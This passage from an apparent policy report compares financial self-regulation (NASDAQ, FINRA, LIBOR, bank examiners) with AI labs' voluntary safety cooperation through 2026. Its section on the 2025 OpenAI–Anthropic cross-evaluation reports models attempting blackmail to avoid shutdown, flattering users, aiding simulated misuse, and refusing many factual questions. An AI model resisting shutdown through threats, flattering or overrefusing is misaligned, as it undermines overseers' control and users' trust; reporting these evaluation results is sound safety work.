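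Trading volume and the other usual causes of wide spreads could not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported this on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. Nearly all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together.

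Some economists disagreed. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, a reply to the similarly titled original study, attributed the pattern to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not it quotes the best price. A dealer then gains little business by narrowing its spread. This could explain wide spreads in general, but not why they suddenly halved when newspapers reported the pattern.

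In August 1996, the SEC concluded that the NASD had known of signs of the pricing convention for years without investigating them properly. The NASD had also been lax when dealers reported trades late or refused to honor their own quotes, yet it had vigorously pursued a group of small traders whom the dealers disliked. The SEC blamed the dealers' excessive influence over the association. It censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

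NASDAQ dealers had no written agreement, but they could see who had posted each quote. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that this may have let them harass or refuse to trade with any dealer who narrowed a spread. They found, as they had predicted, that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could post quotes anonymously. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI firms can similarly keep to a common pace because each can see when a rival breaks it. Better monitoring helps rivals cooperate whether or not the public benefits.

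FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (Bureaucracy Times, November 2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. The SEC must now decide whether to keep one of the main safeguards adopted after the scandal thirty years ago.

### Investment banks that volunteered for supervision

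In 2004, the SEC began a program to supervise large investment banks as whole groups, including parent companies that it had no legal power to regulate. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. In return, their brokerage arms could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Joining also spared them separate supervision by the European Union, which required foreign banking groups to have an adequate supervisor at home.

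The SEC's program was voluntary public supervision rather than self-regulation, but it had a similar weakness. The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2008 that staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its heavy concentration in mortgage securities, and had not made the bank reduce the risk. Bear Stearns was meeting the program's capital requirements when it collapsed in March 2008, so the requirements themselves were part of the problem, and enforcing them more strictly would not have saved the bank.

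The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that several of the five banks had more debt relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006. This casts doubt on critics' common claim that the program caused the crisis by allowing the banks to borrow much more.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the program on September 26, 2008. He said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and complained that banks could opt in or out. By then the program had almost nothing left to supervise, because Lehman had failed, Bear Stearns had been absorbed by JPMorgan, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two banks had placed themselves under the Federal Reserve.

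Even after the crisis, *Wall Street as Community of Fate* argued for self-regulation, with the financial industry taking direct responsibility for preventing threats to the whole system. Nuclear operators had accepted that kind of responsibility because one accident could ruin them all. Banks have less reason to police each other if they expect the government to rescue them.

### The bankers' association and LIBOR

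The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Hundreds of trillions of dollars in loans and other contracts depended on it. The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran it from the 1980s. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. With a panel of 16, the association discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and published the average of the other eight.

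LIBOR was the average of the middle eight figures that banks submitted, which protected it from a single extreme figure but not from small false ones. If one of those eight banks lowered its figure by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in the middle eight, LIBOR fell by 0.01 points. On a three-month contract worth $100 billion, that would move about $2.5 million from one party to the other. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the figures to adjust them, and sometimes coordinated with other banks.

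During the financial crisis, banks had another reason to lie. The association published each figure under the bank's name, so a bank that honestly reported a high figure signaled to the market that other banks were reluctant to lend to it. Some banks understated their figures to look healthy. A lab that published its own estimate of how dangerous its models were would be similarly tempted to understate it, especially if rivals published lower estimates.

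Newspapers questioned the LIBOR figures in the spring of 2008, and the British Bankers' Association reviewed its system but left the basic method in place. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million, and other banks later paid billions more. A review for the British government, led by the financial regulator Martin Wheatley, concluded that the association should no longer run LIBOR. The association represented the banks it was supposed to oversee and had little power to punish them. Parliament then put the rate under public regulation and made manipulating it a crime.

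### What FINRA achieves

FINRA's rules and penalties have not eliminated misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's public records to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Their definition of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a payment, penalties from regulators and dismissals for wrongdoing.

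About 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. Including those who kept their jobs, nearly three-quarters of offenders were in the industry a year later.

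Firms that hired advisers with a history of misconduct tended to have worse records themselves. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents, who may be less likely to look up an adviser's history. FINRA's public disclosure of these histories seems to have protected mainly the people who knew how to use it.

These figures don't show that FINRA is useless. Egan and colleagues could find the offenders only because FINRA requires firms to report them, and nobody knows how common misconduct would be without it. Because membership is compulsory, there is no comparable group of brokers outside the system. Researchers have the same problem with the nuclear institute.

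Investment advisers, a related profession, provide a better comparison. After the financial crisis, Congress moved many medium-sized advisers from SEC to state supervision. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) found that customer complaints against these advisers then rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to the usual rate. The quality of supervision evidently affects conduct, although the study compared two kinds of public regulator.

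Counts of penalties are harder to interpret. FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22 percent in 2025, while total sanctions rose by 77 percent to $154 million, according to a law firm's analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* adds that compensation for customers fell by 35 percent. Fewer cases could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA caught less misconduct.

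FINRA also missed the largest fraud of its time. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, though he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority. Irwin (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*, notes that neither FINRA nor the SEC acted until Madoff confessed in 2008. The SEC had received detailed warnings for years, so putting a public agency in charge does not guarantee that it will act on them.

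### Supervisors stationed inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his proposed embedded evaluators. At the largest American banks, teams from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) monitor the business all year, and some examiners have worked from offices inside the banks. The teams read internal reports, question managers and examine individual loans. Their findings are confidential, but the examiners can order a bank to correct a problem, and their agencies can fine it or restrict its business.

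Banking law addresses some of Karpf's objections to the AI version. The OCC pays its examiners from fees that every national bank must pay, so a bank cannot cut off the examiners' salaries over findings it dislikes. Senior examiners must generally wait a year after leaving government before taking a job at a bank they examined. These rules reduce the pressure on examiners, though a well-paid job in the industry can still tempt them.

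But banks could sometimes switch supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis, in which several of the largest institutions it supervised had failed. AI labs that could choose among competing evaluators might also look for the most lenient one.

There is good evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared them with similar banks that ranked lower only because their districts had bigger banks. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew just as fast and were no less profitable. If AI works the same way, embedded evaluators could make labs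 more careful without slowing them down.

Examiners stationed at a bank can still miss problems if the bank controls what they see. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its London office, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data about the trading unit out of its regular reports, and that the OCC had failed to notice. An AI lab could mislead an on-site evaluator in the same way by choosing which training runs to mention. The evaluator would need independent records, such as logs of computer use, to check what managers said.

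### What a private AI body would lack

A private body could copy much of FINRA's rulebook by contract. Its members could agree to inspections, fines and published findings, but without a law they could also agree to weaker terms or leave.

| FINRA's power | What the law contributes | What a private AI body could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Most brokers cannot trade without it | Admit labs that want to join |
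| Rules | They have legal force once the SEC approves them | Bind labs that have signed a contract |
| Examinations | A broker that withholds records can be barred | See what the contract allows |
| Fines | A broker that refuses to pay can lose its business | Keep a deposit that the lab paid in advance |
| Expulsion | It usually ends a broker's business | Withdraw a certificate |
| Public supervision | The SEC can change rules, hear appeals and act directly | None, unless a government agrees to provide it |

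The law also gives FINRA some protection from lawsuits, including under competition law. A private AI body lacks this legal backing, but commercial pressure might make up for part of it, for example if large customers or insurers refused to deal with labs that had lost the body's certificate. This would work only if those companies cared more about the certificate than about getting the best model.

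In an essay on the lessons of financial crises for AI regulation, Steele (2026), a former assistant Treasury secretary, accepts that a self-regulatory body could handle part of that regulation. He worries about a system that favors a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", but not a substitute for one.

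The record in finance mostly supports Steele. FINRA is useful for examining thousands of firms under rules that the SEC can change, whereas the NASD did badly when a rule threatened the income of its most powerful members. But his position leaves open how a public agency would get the necessary expertise. Thomas argues that a self-regulator could pay AI engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to let a federal agency do.

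*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, sets out design conditions for an AI body of this kind. It compares companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before 2008. It therefore proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for writing the standards, while the labs pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations.

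They would also combine the labs' funding and model access in multi-year agreements, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include unreleased models that the lab used internally. This condition addresses the weakness of the 2004 program, which banks could leave when they chose, but the penalty for leaving must be large enough to keep a lab in the agreement when staying becomes expensive.

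Their other conditions reflect differences between AI and brokerage. An evaluation might reveal how to carry out a cyberattack, so the body would need rules for handling secret findings before any arose. Evaluators would need stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that they did not use the job as a route to working at a lab. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats. Nobody yet knows how to reliably measure the danger of a frontier model, so the body would certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of approving a model once.

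That last proposal makes sense given how quickly models change, but it carries a risk seen in the chemical industry, where auditors certified management procedures and later studies found no effect on emissions or accidents. A broker's examiner can check whether a customer's money is in the right account, but an AI evaluator who can check only whether a lab followed its procedures will need another way to find out whether they work.

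## Joint tests, the Frontier Model Forum and voluntary pledges, 2023 to 2026

Before September 2026 the frontier labs had built nothing as strong as FINRA. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models once, the leading labs had funded an industry nonprofit, and companies had signed two sets of pledges to governments. Anthropic had also promised, on its own, to stop development if it could not make its models safe. None of these steps gave anyone outside a lab the power to punish it.

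### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The two companies ran their tests in June and July 2025 and published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each accessed the other's models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses, and each relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run.

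OpenAI tested whether Claude followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether users could talk it out of its safety training, how often it made up facts, and whether it schemed. Claude did slightly better than o3 on conflicting instructions but worse at resisting manipulation. On hard factual questions, it refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts.

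Anthropic focused on how models behave in long, strange situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's paper, agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Staff also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to do something harmful.

OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. Every model sometimes flattered users, and every model attempted blackmail when a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong reason to avoid being shut down. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about sabotage or loss of control by any of them. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery, except with o3.

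Anthropic praised one OpenAI model and criticized three, so fear of its rival's report does not seem to have made it lenient.

The model rankings are less reliable than the findings of individual failures. OpenAI developed some of its test conversations against particular OpenAI models and then replayed them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. In one scenario, Claude matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to score many of the results, and its test format may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Both companies warned that artificial scenarios are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use.

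### What the test cost and what it changed

No launch depended on the results, and neither company faced a penalty for a bad one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the results were published, so the faults Anthropic reported were in models that OpenAI had just replaced. A lab that intended to race could have tolerated the same embarrassment.

The exercise gave outsiders some information they would not otherwise have had, because each lab let a competitor publish its failures. But OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, so apart from the relaxed safeguards, it had little more access than a paying customer.

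There is little sign that the test changed any model. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and it credited GPT-5's improvements to its own training methods. But it said the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its internal tests. Anthropic released its test materials, which may matter more in the long run than the scores. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the results to businesses as a guide to what they should check before adopting GPT-5.

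A commercial dispute broke out after the testing but before publication. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on August 1 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, in their work on GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI called its use "industry standard". According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

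In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint test. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety staff to keep their access and hoped such tests would happen more regularly. Despite the dispute over products, both companies published their safety work four weeks later. But a tester that depends on a rival's permission can lose it suddenly for reasons unrelated to safety.

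### The second test

More than a year later, the two companies had published no second round, though they came close to agreeing on one. The Information first reported this in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Under the proposed terms, each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, but not unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

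Drawing on a podcast's account, Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then lapsed for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles, one of which is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. That seems a minor risk here, because the agreement covered models that any customer could already query.

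His other obstacle, liability, is more plausible. If a lab released a model after a rival had warned it in writing of a danger, anyone who later sued would have proof that the lab knew. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A binding test with that risk attached would have been a much more costly signal than the 2025 test, and harder for a careless lab to accept. If liability did stop the deal, the labs gave up on mutual testing just when it would have become informative. But nobody outside the companies knows whether it did, and concern about competition law could also have stopped the deal.

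Government institutes also test the labs' models. They have done so before release, which makes their results more useful than rivals' for deciding whether to launch, but they too depend on the labs' consent. On September 25, 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would give the UK's AI Security Institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Any refusal by Anthropic was temporary, because the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Ten days before Kelly's article, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. Labs can evidently cooperate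 more closely with one another while limiting a public institute's access to their models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' longest-running joint project is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum director's testimony to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six members. Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

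A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build frontier models, have a documented record of safety work and intend to contribute. These criteria offer some protection against adverse selection, but the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes no penalty for a member whose record gets worse. Each member has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. These directors are probably well placed to agree on a public position, but they do not decide when a model is ready.

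The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Even if the members provided all of the 2025 revenue, their contributions would have averaged only $500,000 each. Thomas suggests a self-regulator could pay an AI engineer about $1 million, and the Forum's entire 2025 revenue would cover three such salaries.

It also runs a separate AI Safety Fund of about $12 million, financed by the four founding companies, charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The test is a clear benefit to the public, since safety teams, academics and regulators can all use it, and other labs can do so without joining the Forum.

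The Forum's members share information confidentially, which is the main Forum activity that outsiders could not do for themselves. They signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum was announced. It covers flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of methods for evading safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier labs that were not members.

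The update does not give the number of exchanges or name any product that a member fixed or delayed because of them. The Forum has good reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw would help attackers. The nuclear institute also kept its findings secret, but it graded every plant, and a federal agency could act on those findings. The Forum's members choose what to share, and outsiders cannot tell what they leave out.

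The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. Six of the briefs date from 2026 and cover subjects including the security of AI agents, incident reporting and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. The Forum has also begun to settle shared definitions. Its May 2025 brief on biology, for example, described an emerging consensus on the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Labs would need this kind of agreement before they could promise one another to stop at a particular level of danger.

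### Sharing information about copying

The most concrete cooperation known from 2026 served the members' commercial interests. In February, the Forum published a brief on "adversarial distillation", the copying of models against their owners' wishes, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy models this way.

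Even this had legal limits. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, US competition authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law. They made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and the uncertainty has made AI companies cautious.

The pattern resembles Responsible Care, which seems to have prevented accidents that would have cost its members money but did not reduce their pollution. A lab that detects copying protects its own sales. Detection could still help slow the race, because copying shrinks the lead that lets a group of labs slow down without being overtaken. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards. But the arrangement does not require members to use their longer lead for safety.

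Critics such as Romero see the Forum's existence as a sign that the race was never real. A more modest criticism is that membership is weak evidence that a lab intends to slow down, because a lab with no such intention would gain credit from joining and give up almost nothing. The Forum points to its results, especially the grants and the sharing agreement, and argues that the information has helped members make their models safer. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the Forum does nothing, but it doesn't answer the more modest criticism, since a racing lab would also want to learn about flaws in its products.

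### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

The Forum's members also do best in the main study of whether companies kept their promises. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

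*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed 76 percent of the time and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

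| Company | Score | Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The average was 53 percent. (Adobe, the remaining company, appears at 37 percent in the text, but the averages work only if it scored 50.)

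The companies scored highest on promises that required little of them or helped sell a product. All 16 described what their models could do, which customers want to know. Half the companies earned full marks on watermarking AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that generate either.

Companies scored lower on the commitments that demanded more of them. They averaged about 17 percent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

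A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also favors large companies with staff to write reports, because it measures disclosure.

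It is also unclear from the scores whether the pledges changed anything. Forum members averaged 74 percent and other companies 41 percent, but the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report within about six months on what they have done, so that outsiders can see what is new. The White House set up no monitoring or penalties, so a company that scored 13 percent faced the same consequences as one that scored 83 percent.

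### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made more demanding promises. Each promised to publish a framework that defined intolerable levels of risk and explained how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

Outsiders can easily check the first promise. Twelve companies had published policies by 2025, though not all had signed in Seoul. The Forum helped by publishing technical reports on how to write and apply the frameworks.

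The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. A lab could keep the promise by setting the threshold high. The promise would constrain a lab only if it set the threshold in good faith, reached it, and lacked the safeguards to continue, a situation Anthropic expected to face.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

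Anthropic had made such a promise before Seoul, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards for each. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level for which the company had no adequate safeguards. The policy described the second and third levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

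Anthropic says this worked fairly well at first. The company built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet the third level, and activated those safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement. Anthropic counts this as a success for its "race to the top", although governments were also pressing labs for such policies at the time.

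Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026, before it reached the higher levels. Its reasons included the political climate, unclear test results and rivals that had not made the same promise. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

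Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, to show how hard the strictest requirements would be to meet alone. RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have technically kept the promise by defining the later levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

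The two-lab game makes the decision easy to understand, because a self-interested lab will want to break an unconditional promise to stop once its rivals race. A promise to stop if rivals stop too would be easier to keep, and could provide the assurance that labs need in a stag hunt. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

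In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted and publish their conclusions. This could tell outsiders more than the old policy did. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, the models it had in February did not yet require a review, and a critical review would not stop a launch. Anthropic can also change the policy quickly, and it issued three further versions between the start of April and the end of May.

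According to Williams and Freund, the original policy always included a commitment to regular updates, so Anthropic did not break its own rules by revising it. But many people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to a lab's safety promises. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Fearon's terms, though, a promise is convincing because it ties the hands of whoever makes it. The only penalty for revising this one was damage to Anthropic's reputation, which the company judged it could bear.

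Of the labs' voluntary steps up to that point, the pause commitment was the most likely to slow development, because the joint test, the Forum and the White House pledges did not require anyone to delay anything. Anthropic chose to withdraw the commitment before it could require a pause. Beyond that choice, the commitment gives no evidence of how a lab would behave when a promise to stop became hard to keep.

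### Effects on law

President Biden issued an executive order with mandatory requirements three months after the first White House pledges. The next administration rescinded it, but the pledges remained in place.

The later laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the labs' own policies, and legislators may have copied mainly what the labs could easily accept. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, which the leading ones already did, but does not require them to stop if their safeguards are inadequate.

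The Forum also represents its members in Washington. It has submitted five public comments to federal agencies since 2024 and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Its advice may have improved the rules, since its members know more about frontier models than officials do. But if agencies come to depend on that advice, a campaign for stricter rules will cost more, as in the forestalling model.

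## The industry standards body, the White House accord and AI legislation

Cooperation can forestall a law only if someone was willing to pass one. The year 2026 is the best test so far of the claim that voluntary action prevents legislation, because the frontier labs began writing common rules while the White House, Congress and several states were deciding whether to write their own. By the end of September, the federal government had a voluntary accord instead of a regulator. Two months earlier, however, Illinois had enacted the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier labs.

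### How a public regulator became a private one

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked President Biden's order, which placed mandatory requirements on developers, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more permanent arrangement, an AI standards body. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted it to be US-led and modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, instead of a new federal agency. It would test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that its funding should "likely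 mostly come from industry", so that it could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large tests.

On July 20, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) describes the Treasury's version as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official.

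White House officials drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. The draft stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. Stan says the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since public objections from two powerful companies could have led the draft's supporters in government to abandon it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

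This order of events counts against the simplest version of the forestalling claim, that the three labs offered a private body to stop a public one. The labs first wanted the government involved and turned to a private plan when that failed, much as the Clinton administration turned to voluntary energy programs after its tax proposal collapsed. The companies that reportedly stopped the order did so by objecting to it, and they had no voluntary scheme to offer instead.

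But the White House's instruction did tie cooperation to delay, because once officials were waiting for the labs to agree, any of the three could postpone public rules, even unintentionally, by holding out for different terms. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the labs had at least begun talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later.

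### What the Standards Authority would do

On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave more detail about the plan, reporting that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Besides working on testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications, the authority would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This could matter a great deal, because replacing the separate danger thresholds that companies chose after Seoul with a shared one would give outsiders a basis for accusing a lab of breaking its promise.

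The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add their own tests. Outsiders will learn more about the models if the private tests supplement CAISI's. But if labs start treating the private tests as a replacement, the government will lose access to information even though the law hasn't changed.

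The group was also discussing who should run the authority. The names included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list, though 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

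Such people would give the authority expertise and contacts in both parties, but some would also bring conflicts of interest. METR evaluates frontier models and might need the authority's certificate, and Christiano would advise a body that sets standards for OpenAI.

In late September 2026 the authority was still a plan. 李 reports that the membership rules were undecided, and the labs had announced no enforcement powers. Without those rules, nobody could judge whether the authority would resemble the nuclear operators' institute or the chemical companies' program.

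### Who the standards might shut out

Three companies are designing standards that may later apply to their competitors. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accepts that AI needs guardrails. In the blog post where he accused the dominant labs of forming a cartel, he wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

Developers of open models worry more specifically about rules they cannot follow. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI, which runs its models on computers it controls, could easily follow a rule that every frontier developer must monitor its users, but a company that gives its model away could not. Whether such a rule is a sensible precaution or a barrier to competitors depends on how dangerous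 the model is, and the three labs would have a commercial interest in how that question is answered.

According to 李, the authority's first evaluations are not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The exemption would spare these developers the early costs, but it could still hurt them if large customers began to insist on a certificate they couldn't get. It also leaves a gap in safety, because a capable model is just as dangerous when it comes from a company outside the group.

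SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that a separate industry alliance had proposed its own guidelines. Competition between standards would make it harder for three labs to exclude anyone. It would also let a developer choose the easiest standard, as Countrywide did when it changed banking supervisors.

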